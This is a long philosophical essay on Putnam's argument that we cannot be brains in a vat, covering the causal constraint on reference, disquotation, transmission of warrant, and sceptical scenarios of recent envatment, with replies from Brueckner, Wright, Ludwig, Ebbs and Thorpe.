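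The impulse reading is less secure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the sentence means "I am in electronic state Q", the brain might well be in that state, depending on how we identify it. If Q is whatever state usually leads a brain to produce the sentence, then a brain that has just been reading about scepticism may be in Q, and its sentence may be true. The table instead builds the meaning from "brain" and "vat", which the brain would have used mostly in connection with hallucinated anatomy lessons and breweries. This method seems better, because people understand new sentences by combining words they know.

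The fourth row takes "I" to refer to the brain, but the word may instead refer to the program feature responsible for the body the brain seems to have. The sentence would still be false, because the program presents that body as walking about with its brain in its skull.

Putnam concludes that if we are brains in a vat, the sentence "We are brains in a vat", as we use it, is false, or at any rate not true. He also draws a more modest conclusion, which does not depend on the table: whatever the brain's sentence means, it does not mean what ours does. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, compares the brains to people whose language has no words for "neutrino" or "rest mass". Such people cannot say or think that neutrinos have no rest mass, and this would be so even if their sentences happened to sound like ours. Since we *can* think that we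 are brains in a vat, Putnam infers that we are not. (Whether we may assume that we can think this, without first knowing that we have bodies, is a separate dispute.)

In a footnote, Ludwig mentions a way the brains might describe their situation by accident. If they affect one another through the machine, their word "people" has a regular causal connection with brains, and their word "world" has one with the vat. A translator who considered only what the words apply to might then translate "We are people in the world" as "We are brains in the vat". The brains would be saying something true about brains and a vat, but the sentence would not alarm them. Ludwig adds that if this translation is wrong, it must be because "people" and "world" play a different role in their language from "brain" and "vat" in ours.

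### Why the scenario is possible but not actual

Putnam grants that his story breaks no physical law and fits everything we have experienced, but he says that it "cannot possibly be true". These claims are compatible because both what a sentence means and whether it is true can vary from one possible world to another.

The sentence "The English language never came into existence" describes a way history could have gone. But it is false whenever anyone writes it, because if English had never existed, nobody could write in it. The inhabitants of such a world could not use our sentence to describe it, although we can.

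To put this more exactly, let "brain in a vat" stand for Putnam's whole scenario, and let $V(u, w)$ be the truth value of "I am a brain in a vat" when it has the meaning that speakers in world $u$ give it and describes the speaker's situation in world $w$. Let $E$ be a world in which we have bodies and $B$ a world in which we are brains in a vat. Then:

$$V(E,E) = \text{false}, \qquad V(E,B) = \text{true}, \qquad V(B,B) = \text{false}$$

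The scenario is possible because the middle value is true, since the sentence correctly describes $B$ when our words have the meaning they have in $E$. But people who use the sentence to describe their own actual situation speak the language of their own world, so only the first and last values matter, and both are false. When Putnam calls the sentence necessarily false, he means that nobody in any world can say it truly of themselves. As Ludwig puts it, we might have been such brains, but we cannot actually be what *we* mean by "brains in a vat".

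Barbara Montero's story *I Was a Brain in a Vat*, published in the journal *Think* in spring 2025, is a thought experiment directed against Putnam. Scientists grow the narrator's brain from stem cells and keep it in a vat for nineteen years, where it seems to itself to be a student obsessed with scepticism. Surgeons then put it into the body of a dead construction worker, and the narrator sues the scientists for experimenting without consent. The defence lawyers, relying on Putnam, argue that the narrator's word "vat" referred to the vats in which hallucinated parents made strawberry jelly, so "I am a brain in a vat" was false, and therefore nobody was keeping the narrator in a vat. The narrator insists that the sentence was true, but the narrator's lawyers eventually win by conceding that it was false and pointing out that their client was in a vat anyway.

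The defence's argument is bad because the court speaks English, and in English it is true that the plaintiff was a brain in a vat, whatever the plaintiff's own words meant at the time. Putnam didn't make this argument, and he never denied that an outsider could say such a thing about a brain in a vat.

The narrator's claim to have spoken truly inside the vat challenges Putnam more directly, and it is plausible. But the brain may have acquired the word "vat" from the scientists, who spoke English, knew about vats and taught it philosophy. Putnam rules this out by stipulating that there are no scientists. The story would count against him only if we would still think the brain was right had the machinery arisen by chance and nobody ever known what a vat was. Any readers who would think so have a reason to reject the causal constraint.

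### Is the causal constraint true?

The constraint allows reference by description, so it seems that a brain could refer to its surroundings as "whatever causes my experiences". The brain has experiences, and some of them cause others, so it has had contact with everything the description mentions. The phrase would then refer to the machinery, just as Le Verrier's description referred to Neptune. The brain could also refer to itself as "the thing that has these experiences", and even to brains in general as "things of the same kind as me".

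But these phrases don't enable it to say that it is a brain in a vat. "I am a thing of the same kind as me" is true of everyone, so the brain learns nothing from it. To describe a vat, it would need words such as "container" and "liquid", which it learned from the hallucination in the same way as "vat", so the constraint applies to them too. Some of its words, such as those for number or shape, may mean the same as ours, but Putnam's argument requires that these are too few to describe a brain or a vat. The brain can still have the sceptic's vaguer doubt about what causes its experiences, and in its case the doubt would be well founded.

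Defenders of the constraint often stress how little it assumes. It gives only a necessary condition for a word to refer to a thing. A full causal theory would specify exactly which causal connections make a word refer, and no such theory is universally accepted. Semantic internalists hold that a person's internal states completely determine what her words refer to and when her sentences are true, yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even internalists such as Searle appear to accept the constraint.

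An internalist can accept a causal condition, as Searle does in *Intentionality* (1983), where he makes causation part of the content of perception. When you see a car, your experience presents the car as the cause of that experience, so if no car is causing it, you don't see one. Searle can therefore agree that a hallucinating brain does not see any particular tree, but he holds that the brain would have the same mental contents as you. He says that each of us already is a brain in a vat, and "the vat is a skull". On his view, the brain's thought "there is a tree in front of me" means the same as yours but is false, and its thought "I am a brain in a vat" would presumably be true.

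So the version of the constraint that Searle can accept is too weak for Putnam's argument. Putnam needs the claim that the brain's general words have a different *meaning* from ours, and internalists reject it. He also needs more than the bare rule about having no causal interaction at all, because the brain interacts with a vat all the time. To exclude that connection he has to say that it is of the wrong kind, which takes him at least part of the way towards a causal theory. (For Putnam, the right kind of connection is one that links a particular word to a particular sort of thing. This is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption.)

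Ludwig thinks Putnam's examples support only the weaker claim. Suppose I say "The bald man in the corner is a spy" when the corner is empty. I am not referring to anyone, but my words mean what they would have meant if a bald man had been there. Similarly, when the brain thinks "There's a tree in front of me", it may fail to refer to any particular tree and still mean exactly what we mean, in which case its thought is an ordinary mistake. Putnam says in a footnote that he uses "refer" only for things that exist, which makes this interpretation hard to avoid. Ludwig accepts that Putnam intended the stronger claim, since otherwise the sceptic would have no reason to disagree with him. But he thinks the examples persuade us because we are thinking about particular things.

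This seems right about Churchill, who was a particular man, but less so about the spilt paint. Trees exist on Earth, and the person on the distant planet seems to lack the idea of a tree altogether, rather than to be mistaking an empty space for one. But he has only one puzzling image, whereas the brain has thousands of connected beliefs about roots, leaves, timber and autumn, so it is much less obvious that the brain lacks the idea of a tree. Putnam would say that adding more words and images does not help if none of them has the right connection to the world, but an internalist would reply that this is what he has to prove.

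Ludwig also questions Putnam's charge that his opponents rely on magic. Putnam faults them for not explaining how thoughts are about things, but causal theories do not explain why causal connections should make thoughts be about things either. *External Reference and Residual Magic* goes further, arguing that Putnam's own theory still relies on hidden magical powers because his robust notion of reference depends on the internalist assumptions he attacks. The causal constraint can survive Ludwig's version of the complaint. People knew that plants need light long before they knew why, and reference might likewise require causal contact even if nobody can explain how it works. But Putnam can then no longer reject the rival view merely because it offers no explanation, so his argument depends more on his examples. By 1988 he had himself stopped demanding an explanation of reference, and denied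 that all cases of it share a single nature that science could describe.

Ludwig's main criticism concerns how we know what we are thinking. Putnam's examples depend on two people whose thoughts seem the same to introspection but are about different things. If you and a lifelong brain in a vat both think "There's a tree", your thought is about a tree and the brain's is about, say, a feature of a program. You know what you are thinking by introspection, if you know it at all, and not by investigating what caused your past thoughts. But if introspection is exactly the same in both cases, you cannot use it to determine which thought you are having. It follows, Ludwig argues, that you do not know what you think, which he regards as incoherent.

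Putnam could avoid this result by saying that we can tell the two cases apart by introspection, because what a thought is about affects what it is like to have it. But then he can no longer describe two people who are the same on the inside but are thinking about different things, and his examples no longer support the causal constraint. Ludwig traces the problem to a picture of the mind as a theatre in which we inspect images, as we might inspect paint on paper, and then ask what they represent. He points out that Putnam can identify the supposedly neutral image only by calling it an image of a tree.

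Ludwig allows that externalism may be true. He thinks our surroundings could determine what our thoughts are about, provided that they also determine what introspection reveals. He objects that Putnam reaches the causal constraint by separating what our thoughts are about from what introspection reveals.

Burge gave externalists a different reply in 1988. When you think "I am thinking that there is a tree", your thought contains the thought that there is a tree, so "tree" refers to the same thing in both. You therefore cannot be wrong that you are thinking it, even if you cannot tell your thought apart from the brain's. Ludwig replies that this is a very thin kind of self-knowledge. The brain has it too, since it is right about its own thought when it thinks "I am thinking that there is a tree", whatever that thought is about.

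## Does the argument prove that you are not a brain in a vat?

If Putnam is right about reference, the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false when you use it, whether you are a lifelong brain in a vat or have a normal body. So you can know that the sentence is false without knowing which of the two you are. But the sceptic asked how you know that you are not a brain in a vat, not how you know that the sentence is false.

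A person can know that a sentence is false without knowing what its falsity rules out. If a reliable friend tells you that the sentence inside a sealed envelope is false, you still don't know what it was about. Your own sentences are not sealed in envelopes, but if you are a brain in a vat, "I am a brain in a vat" is about something like program features, and it can be false while you float in nutrients. Putnam therefore needs a further step from the sentence to the fact. (Here "brain in a vat" always means a lifelong one.)

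### Brueckner's two cases

Anthony Brueckner reconstructed the argument in 1986 in a way that makes the gap easy to see. He later wrote "brain\*" and "vat\*" for the things that the words "brain" and "vat" refer to in vat-English. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, a brain\* is the program feature that causes experiences of brains, and a vat\* is the one that causes experiences of vats. The argument takes the two cases in turn:

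1. Either I am a brain in a vat and speak vat-English, or I am not one and speak English.
2. If I am a brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am a brain\* in a vat\*.
3. If I am a brain in a vat, I am not a brain\* in a vat\*, since a brain is not a program feature.
4. So if I am a brain in a vat, my sentence is false.
5. If I am not a brain in a vat, my sentence is true if and only if I am a brain in a vat.
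6. So if I am not a brain in a vat, my sentence is false.
7. So my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false.

None of this requires me to know which case I am in. Line 5 does use *disquotation*, the step from a quoted sentence to its use, but only on the assumption that I speak English, where it is harmless. To reach a conclusion about myself I need three more lines:

8. So my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true.
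9. My sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat.
10. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Line 8 follows from line 7 by the usual rules for "not" and "true". Line 9 uses disquotation again, this time without assuming that I speak English. Brueckner thought in 1986 that I was not justified in using it. If I am a brain in a vat, the correct statement of when my sentence is true has asterisks in it. So it seems I can know line 9 only if I know that I speak English, which I can know only if I already know that I am not a brain in a vat. Brueckner later called this kind of argument "epistemically circular", a term he took from William Alston, because knowing one of its premises requires knowing its conclusion.

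### The short argument

A shorter version does not say what the brain's words refer to, only what they do not refer to:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

This is close to what Putnam intended. According to the online philosophy index PhilPapers, he explained in replies to critics in the 1990s that his argument has only two premises, disquotation and some causal constraint on reference.

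Brueckner discussed a version of the argument that uses the word "tree". He noticed that "my word 'tree' refers to trees" seems to imply that there are trees, which no sceptic will grant, so he proposed the weaker premise that *if* my word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to trees. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this helps. If there is no such kind of thing as a tree, then on a common view of such words "tree" has no meaning, and so the weaker premise has none either. Thorpe and Wright avoid the problem by using "refers" in a sense that allows a word to refer to things that don't exist. In this sense "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats, even if there have never been any.

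Thorpe and Wright also give the argument in terms of concepts. If you were in the classical vat scenario, you could not have the concept of a brain in a vat. But you do have that concept, since you can follow the discussion, so you are not in the scenario. They see no important difference between the two versions, because they take having a concept of a kind of thing to be the same as having a concept whose expression in words would refer to that kind.

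Jane McIntyre, who in 1984 was one of the first to set out the short argument, also raised the obvious objection to it. Someone who accepts the premise about brains in vats, but does not know whether she is one, no longer seems entitled to say that her word "brain" refers to brains. This is another form of Brueckner's worry about line 9.

### Disquotation in a language you cannot identify

David Christensen replied in 1993 that disquotation is valid in both English and vat-English. I may not know which of these I speak, but I know that I speak the one I speak, and this is all I need to disquote. Wright makes the same reply with an example from fiction, the Scarlet Pimpernel, who rescues aristocrats from the guillotine under a secret identity. People who don't know who he is still know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" names the Scarlet Pimpernel. Similarly, I can know that "snow" refers to snow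 even if I cannot say what kind of stuff snow is.

A critic can answer that I know only that the sentence "'Snow' refers to snow" is true, but do not know the fact it states. Brueckner once made this point himself, but by 2003 he held that knowing how to disquote is part of understanding one's own language, whatever that language is. The earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports his original view.

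Wright calls the critic's restriction "mere legislation", and he seems to have the stronger argument. On Putnam's view, Oscar's word "water" would refer to something else if he had grown up on Twin Earth. If Oscar had to rule that out before he could know that "water" refers to water, he would have to do chemistry to know what he was asking for when he asked for water. An externalist who accepts that people ordinarily know what their words mean cannot require such a check of Oscar, and it is hard to see why she should require one of someone wondering whether he is a brain in a vat.

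Wright's own version of the argument brings out why it has to be in the first person:

1. My language disquotes.
2. Brains in a vat are not what "brain in a vat" refers to in vat-English.
3. "Brain in a vat" is a meaningful expression in my language.
4. So in my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in a vat.
5. So my language is not vat-English.
6. If I am a brain in a vat, my language is vat-English.
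7. So I am not a brain in a vat.

The argument becomes invalid if you make it about Wright, replacing "my language" with "Wright's language". If Wright is in fact a brain in a vat, his language still disquotes and "brain in a vat" is still a meaningful expression in it, but it does not follow that the expression refers to brains in a vat, because his language is not yours. When you give the argument about yourself, you automatically give it in your own language, so it does follow that "brain in a vat" refers to brains in a vat.

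### Trouble for the other premise

Defending disquotation in this way creates a problem for the claim about vat-English. Suppose I do not know whether I am a brain in a vat, but I am sure that I can disquote either way. Then I should expect my word "brain" to refer to brains even if I am a brain in a vat. But the short argument depends on the premise that my word does not refer to brains if I am one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Kinghan raised this difficulty in 1986 and that Gary Ebbs has developed it.

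Credences make the difficulty more exact. Let $V$ be "I am a brain in a vat" and $R$ be "my word 'brain' refers to brains". Read the premise $V \rightarrow \neg R$ as saying only that $V$ and $R$ are not both true. If I am certain of $R$, then

$$Cr(V \rightarrow \neg R) = 1 - Cr(V \wedge R) = 1 - Cr(V).$$

So if I think there is a 50 per cent chance that I am in a vat, I can be only 50 per cent confident of the premise. To become more confident, I need a reason to believe it that does not assume I am outside the vat.

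Externalism is supposed to supply the reason. I can accept as a general rule that nobody refers to a kind of thing without the right sort of contact with it. But I must also know that a brain in a vat has no such contact with brains, or with trees if the argument is about trees. Whether it does depends on what brains and trees are. Putnam himself held that cats could turn out to be robots, since we can find out what is inside them only by investigating. Perhaps trees could likewise turn out to be features of a computer program. In that case a brain in a vat would have been in contact with trees all its life, and its word "tree" would refer to them.

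*Brains in a Vat* answers with a dilemma. If trees are program features, then being a brain in a vat is compatible with being surrounded by trees, and the sceptic can no longer use the vat to cast doubt on the trees' existence. If trees are not program features, the objection no longer applies. This is a good answer to the sceptic, but it does not establish which alternative is true, so it does not prove that I am outside the vat.

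Thomas Tymoczko suggested a quicker answer, that vat-English is always a language other than the one we are speaking. But vat-English is by definition the language of a lifelong brain in a vat, and I cannot tell from the definition that this language is not mine. In 2000, Bob Hale made a related complaint about Wright's version. Suppose a speaker says that "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in a vat in vat-English. Hale argued that she contradicts the principle of disquotation unless she is speaking some other language, in which case she is assuming that she is not in a vat.

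### Using what the sceptic grants

Noonan (2016), in *Additional reflections on Putnam, Wright and Brains in Vats*, thinks these objections ask too much of Putnam. The sceptic does not claim that I am a brain in a vat. She claims that *even if I have a normal body*, I cannot know that I do. To refute her, Putnam only has to show that if I am not a brain in a vat, I can know that I am not. The reply can therefore assume that I have a body and speak English, because her claim is about that case.

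Noonan uses this to get from a true sentence to the fact it states. One example is the sentence "'Snow is white' means in my language that snow is white".

1. I can know that this sentence is true, whatever it means.
2. I understand the sentence.
3. The sentence in fact means that "snow is white" means in my language that snow is white.
4. So I can know that "snow is white" means in my language that snow is white.

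If I were a brain in a vat, my sentence would not mean this, and Noonan holds that I can know that too. So I can know that I am not a brain in a vat. A brain in a vat could also understand its own version of the quoted sentence, in its own way, and know that it was true, so the sceptic has no special reason to deny that I can do the same. The statement in line 3 about what the sentence means is true if I speak English. I do not have to know it or be able to prove it, because the sceptic has already granted the case in which it is true.

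This seems a fair reply to the sceptic. Like Williamson's view of evidence, it describes what a person in the normal case can know. Someone who wants to find out whether she is in the normal case may feel she has learned only that if she is not in a vat, she can know that she is not. Noonan also needs the premise that philosophical reflection alone can establish that "snow" would mean something different in a vat. He recognises that the sceptic can still attack this premise.

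The earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its key premise from the sceptic as well. Her argument from closure assumes that you know that having a body entails not being a brain in a vat, and that you do not know that you are not a brain in a vat. But you could not know the entailment without the concept of a brain in a vat, and no brain in a vat has this concept. So if her first premise is true, you are not a brain in a vat, and you can come to know this by following the reasoning, which makes her second premise false. You do not beg the question by using the first premise, because you do not have to believe it yourself.

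Thorpe and Wright agree that the sceptic faces a dilemma. If she allows that you understand her hypothesis, the short argument refutes it, and if she denies that you do, you have nothing to worry about. But they think a proof must do more than silence an opponent. It should be able to give someone with a justifiably open mind about the conclusion a justified belief that it is true.

### Knowing from an armchair that water exists

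Thorpe and Wright want a proof to *transmit warrant*. In *Some reflections on the acquisition of warrant by inference*, Wright (2003) counts a valid argument as transmissive, roughly, if having warrant for the premises and seeing that the argument is valid gives you a warrant for the conclusion, "perhaps for the first time". Closure is the weaker principle that if you have warrant for the premises, there is warrant for the conclusion too, though you may have needed the warrant for the conclusion before you could accept the premises.

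A puzzle that Michael McKinsey published in 1991 shows why the distinction matters here. Thorpe and Wright put it in a form that closely matches Putnam's argument:

1. If neither you nor anyone in your speech community had ever had contact with water, you would not have the concept of water.
2. You have the concept of water.
3. So someone in your speech community has had contact with water.

An externalist may think she can know the first premise by philosophical reflection and the second by noticing what she is thinking about. She could then work out that there is water, or at least that there has been some, without investigating the world, but surely someone has to investigate the world to find that out.

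A few philosophers accept that she can know this by reflection alone, but McKinsey does not. In *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority* (2003), he recalls arguing that externalism is incompatible with our having privileged, non-empirical access to our own thoughts. Others reject the first premise, or deny that reflection can establish it. Tyler Burge pointed out that a community with no water might still have the concept of water if its chemists had theorised about H₂O. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye argued that we cannot tell by reflection whether our concept of water is the kind that requires contact with water.

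Martin Davies and Wright offered another solution, on which the argument is valid and you have warrant for both premises, but the warrant does not transmit. Thorpe and Wright explain how this can happen with a story about a zoologist in the Amazon basin. She has malaria, but she sets off up the Rio Purus in a canoe to film a huge jaguar that others have seen there. She comes round a bend, seems to see it lying on a sandbank, and thinks, "That cat really is a magnificent specimen!" Then she remembers her fever and wonders whether she is hallucinating. She tries to reassure herself as follows:

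1. A thought about "that cat" has a definite content only if there is a cat there for it to be about.
2. My thought that that cat is magnificent is a thought of this kind, with a definite content.
3. So there is a cat there, and I am not hallucinating it.

Some philosophers accept the theory of thought in line 1, and the reasoning is valid. But the argument should not reassure someone with malaria who seems to see a cat. As long as she doesn't doubt that the cat is real, she can tell by introspection what she is thinking. Once she suspects that it is a hallucination, and accepts line 1, she must also suspect that her thought is not about anything, even if it seems to be. Her doubt about the conclusion therefore removes her reason for accepting line 2.

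In general, if doubting an argument's conclusion would undermine your grounds for its premises, you cannot use those grounds to overcome that doubt. The same argument could transmit warrant for someone with different grounds, including you on another day. For example, if the zoologist's colleague is standing on the sandbank and radios that the jaguar is real, the zoologist can accept every line of the argument.

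The same diagnosis applies to the water argument. Paul Boghossian imagined Dry Earth, where there is no water and every apparent experience of it is an illusion. If you are an externalist about "water" and seriously wonder whether you live there, you must also wonder whether your word "water" expresses any concept. You can then no longer tell by introspection that you have the concept of water.

### "Charge Not Proven"

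The short argument looks very similar to the water argument, so one might expect it to fail for the same reason. Wright (2000) reports in *Replies* that Mark Sainsbury thought both fail, although he blamed a question-begging use of disquotation in each.

Wright thinks there is an important difference between Dry Earth and the vat. The word "water" is empty on Dry Earth, but if Putnam is right about vat-English, the word "brain" still has a meaning in a vat, though not the one it has in our language. So when you wonder whether you are in a vat, you are not wondering whether your words mean anything, and you can go on assuming that they do. If they do, you can say what they refer to by disquoting: "brain" refers to brains. Unlike the zoologist's doubt, your doubt about the conclusion leaves your grounds for this premise intact.

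In 2022 Thorpe and Wright gave Putnam's argument the verdict "Charge Not Proven", a reference to the verdict Scottish courts long used to acquit people without declaring them not guilty. They stop short of "Not Guilty" because they have found no positive evidence for the premise that you have the concept of a brain in a vat. They point out only that the sceptic who talks about vats is not challenging your ability to think and to say what your words refer to. That gives her a good reason not to object to the premise, but it is not evidence that it is true.

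This defense of Putnam's argument also depends on assuming that the brain in the vat has thoughts with definite content. Putnam suggested several things that its words might refer to, but he said very little about which causal connections are enough for reference, and Thorpe and Wright think later work has hardly filled the gap. Perhaps none of the brain's connections is enough, and it thinks nothing at all. In that case, to wonder whether you were in a vat would be to wonder whether you were thinking anything, and Thorpe and Wright concede that Putnam's argument would not differ in any relevant way from the argument about water.

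The proof that you are not a brain in a vat therefore gets weaker the less such a brain can think. This is odd, since it should be easier to tell yourself apart from something that cannot think. But to exploit this weakness, the sceptic would have to extend her doubt from your knowledge of tables and trees to whether you have any thoughts at all, including thoughts about her argument. *Brains in a Vat* points out about a similar case that if that possibility is actual, you are not reflecting on any sceptical argument.

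Thorpe and Wright ask whether your confidence that you have the concept can survive your doubt about the vat, but their defence takes the externalist premise for granted. Kinghan and Ebbs attack that premise, and a person who is certain that she can disquote still needs an answer to them.

### Can you tell what you have proved?

A brain in a vat could give the short argument in the same words. It would conclude "So I am not a brain in a vat", and this sentence would be true in vat-English, because the brain is not a brain\* in a vat\*. But it would still be in a vat. How do you know that you are not in the same position?

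Thorpe and Wright call this worry "almost embarrassingly confused". The brain can use the same words, but it does not give the same argument, because it lacks the concept of a brain in a vat. If your argument is sound, it proves what it appears to prove, whatever somebody else might prove with the same sounds. (There is some doubt that the brain's argument would even be sound. *Brains in a Vat* counts its first premise as true, because the part after "if" is false in vat-English. The earlier entry on externalism counts it as false, because disquotation holds in vat-English too.)

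A sound argument about the meanings of one's words can still be useless. Wright imagines a man who fears that someone will one day secretly move him to a duplicate Earth, where he will never see his real family again. After about ten years there, his word "Edinburgh" would refer to the duplicate city. So he can reason that in the language of people who have spent ten years on the duplicate planet, "Edinburgh" does not refer to Edinburgh, but in his language it does, and therefore he has not spent the last ten years there. He can repeat this argument soundly every year for the rest of his life, even if his fear comes true.

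The argument does not protect him, because his words would change their meanings without his noticing. In fifteen years he may truly say "I have not spent the last ten years on the duplicate Earth", but by then "the duplicate Earth" may refer to the planet he came from. He will then have proved something different from what he now hopes is true. This does not happen in Putnam's scenario, because the brain has been in the vat from the start and its words have always meant what they mean now. It has no earlier thought, expressed in the same words but with a different meaning, that its proof could fail to establish.

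Perhaps you could fail to prove what you wanted in another way, since externalism does seem to limit our ability to tell one thought from another. Thorpe and Wright describe an eighteenth-century chemist who suspects that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen but does not know in what proportions. He calls H₂O "acqua" and H₂O₂ "hydra". When he thinks that water flows in the Thames, he knows what he is thinking, but he cannot tell by reflection alone whether it is the thought that acqua flows there or the thought that hydra does. (This assumes that what a word like "water" refers to determines which concept it expresses.) You might fear that you likewise know what you have proved but cannot tell it apart from some much less interesting result about program features.

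But unlike the chemist, the brain cannot compare its two candidates and wonder which of them it is thinking about, because one is a thought about real brains and vats, which it cannot have. You might still fear that you have proved only that you are not a brain\* in a vat\*, and that you are a brain in a vat after all. If the causal constraint is true, a brain in a vat could not have this fear, so if you have it, you are not a brain in a vat and the fear is groundless.

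A brain in a vat could give the same reply in its own words, and it would be right too. That may be why the reply reassures so few people. The brain's ability to give it leaves room to suspect that there is some truth about your situation that you cannot think, though it does not show that you might be a brain in a vat.

### Starting from what we already believe

In most of these disputes, philosophers assume that Putnam's argument should convince someone who has no opinion about whether she is in a vat, using only premises she can know without evidence from experience. Brueckner and Wright both said so explicitly. In *How to think about whether we are brains in vats* (2016), Ebbs argues that this was never the aim. Putnam had described his reasoning as neither empirical nor a priori, but as having elements of both.

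Ebbs starts from what we already believe, including what we have learned about brains, computers and the way people use words. According to these beliefs, duplicates of our brains might come into existence by a quantum accident and spend their whole lives in a vat. Ebbs takes Putnam to be showing that we should resist the temptation to add that *we* might be those brains, because it conflicts with our other beliefs about what words refer to. "I am a brain in a vat" looks at first as if it might be true, just as "all general statements are false" does, but when we think it through, we find that it cannot be true if we are the ones considering it.

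On this reading, both premises of the short argument have ordinary support. We believe that "brain" refers to brains because we speak English and know a fair amount about brains. We believe that brains in a vat could not refer to brains because we know what a vat would cut them off from. Kinghan objected that someone who does not know whether she is in a vat is not entitled to this second belief. Ebbs agrees, but says that we do not begin in her position.

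He also doubts that anyone could be in her position and still understand the hypothesis. Someone who gave up every belief about what trees are, and would not call anything a tree, could no longer use the word "tree" competently. She might have many false beliefs about trees and still use the word, but she needs some idea of what she is saying when she uses it. The same goes for "brain" and "vat".

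Ebbs gives the premises a status that Putnam called *contextually a priori*. This means roughly that they are so deeply embedded in our present theory of the world that we cannot describe even a slightly plausible way for them to be false. We could later find such a way, as we have for other principles that once seemed beyond question.

If externalism is true, Putnam's argument identifies a mistake in the reasoning of a sceptic who argues by *reductio*. She moves from "there could be brains in a vat with experiences like ours" to "we might be those brains", and our beliefs about reference do not allow that move. The argument is useful even if we can rely on our beliefs about the world. We believe that we have bodies, and it follows that we are not brains in a vat, but the sceptic has already granted this for the sake of argument, so repeating it does not show where her reasoning goes wrong.

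If someone refuses to start from those beliefs, Ebbs cannot prove to her that she is not a brain in a vat and can only ask her what she means by "vat".

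## Deceptions that the argument from reference does not reach

Suppose Putnam's argument succeeds, and you can know that you have not spent your whole life in a vat. Your brain could still have gone into one last night. Thorpe and Wright describe evil scientists who drug you in your sleep, remove your brain and connect it to a computer, which carries on smoothly from yesterday's experiences. The scientists then accidentally destroy most of what exists outside the vat. (The sceptic doesn't need this last detail, since a brain in a vat could not perceive its surroundings even if they survived.)

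### Why the victim's words keep their meaning

The victim of this *recent envatment* still has the words she learned among real brains and vats. In *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Briesen (2008) compares her to an English speaker who wakes up on Twin Earth without knowing she has moved. Most externalists think her word "water" would eventually come to refer to the local liquid, but nobody thinks this would happen in the first few minutes. So when the computer shows the victim a tiger, her thought "There is a tiger in front of me" is about tigers, and it is false. If she thinks "I am a brain in a vat", her thought is true.

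It is hard to say how long this would last. The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and it came to refer to the island only after a mistake by Marco Polo caught on. In *Brains in a Vat and Memory*, Kraft (2020) takes this example from Gareth Evans and quotes Tim Button's remark that the idea of a precise moment at which the language switches "just seems faintly ludicrous". The victim's sentence is clearly true on the first morning in the vat, but after some years there may be no clear answer to whether it is true.

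Many philosophers conclude that Putnam's argument hardly matters to the sceptic, even if it is sound. Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, lists eight of them. One is Christensen, who had defended the argument's use of disquotation but thought that the possibility of recent envatment seemed to reduce the argument to "little more than a philosophical curiosity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that the hypothesis of recent envatment poses a problem "equivalent in power and plausibility" to the one posed by lifelong envatment. Button, in *Brains in vats and model theory*, defends Putnam's argument but grants that it does not straightforwardly show that nobody removed his brain last night.

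### What you knew last week

Thorpe thinks these philosophers gave up too soon. The sceptic uses closure to move from "you cannot rule out the scenario" to "you do not know *p*", and this works only if *p* is incompatible with the scenario. Briesen's example of *p* is that a keeper petted the tiger at Berlin Zoo last week. Even if your brain was put into the vat five minutes ago, the keeper may have petted the tiger, and you may still know that he did. The sceptic's argument therefore does not undermine most of your beliefs about the past.

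If a sceptic suggests that your brain was put in a vat last night, her argument gives you no reason to doubt some of your earlier beliefs. One of these is that, as recently as last week, nobody was anywhere near being able to keep a human brain alive in a vat and feed it a convincing world. You may use this belief against her, and it makes last night's operation very unlikely.

Thorpe uses a more ordinary case to show that this is a normal way to rule something out. Suppose your laptop vanished while you were looking out of the window, and the evening light on your glass table now gives you exactly the experience of seeing the laptop there. Your present experience does not count against this story, but you know that light almost never does this, so you are justified in believing the laptop is still there.

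Kraft thinks philosophers underestimate how much evidence of this kind there is. Putting people in vats would be expensive, and anyone rich enough to do it would have better uses for their time than targeting you. They would also have had to pick your lock, silence the dog and carry you off without waking your family. The story is even less likely if they then destroyed the universe.

You can't use the same evidence against the classical vat scenario. In that scenario, it may be true that no surgeon can keep a brain alive in a vat, simply because there are no surgeons. But you would not know this, because you would believe it on the basis of a computer-generated world in which surgeons could not do it.

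A sceptic may object that she never granted you any knowledge of last week. Thorpe replies that there are two kinds of sceptic. One kind demands a proof, from premises that don't depend on experience, before she will let you rely on any belief about the world. Thorpe sees no clear reason to satisfy her. The other kind lets you rely on your beliefs until she gives you good reason to doubt them, and then tries to give you one. If her argument attacks only some of your beliefs, you may go on using the rest. Button similarly thinks we should engage with a sceptic who uses our own principles against us, but may ignore one who doesn't.

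This reply makes your belief that you are not a recent victim much more probable than its negation, which is all Thorpe asks for, but it doesn't prove the belief. It also depends on what surgeons can do. You could not use it if you lived in a city where criminals regularly put people's brains in vats, though Putnam's argument would work as well there as anywhere.

### Two deceptions in place of one

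Perhaps the sceptic can challenge your knowledge of the past separately. In a scenario Thorpe calls Embodiment, you were a brain in a vat for most of your life, and nothing else existed. A year ago you acquired a normal body, and the world became roughly what you believe it to be. You have had a year to encounter brains, so you can now think about them, and Putnam's argument doesn't apply. If you cannot rule this out, you don't know what happened before last year. If you also cannot rule out that your brain went into a vat a year ago, you don't know what has happened since. Together the two scenarios seem to cast doubt on everything that the lifelong vat scenario did.

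Thorpe answers each doubt by appealing to beliefs that the doubt does not call into question. Against Embodiment, for example, you can cite this year's evidence, which includes no abandoned vats and no sign that anyone has ever had the technology. The sceptic cannot rescue a failed argument by adding a second that fails in the same way.

She could instead combine the two stories into one, in which you spent your early life in a vat, acquired a body a year ago, and went straight back into a vat. This story calls all your beliefs into doubt at once, so you have no evidence left against it. But you had a body for only a moment, which is too short a time to learn anything about brains, so Putnam's argument applies to this story just as it does to the lifelong vat.

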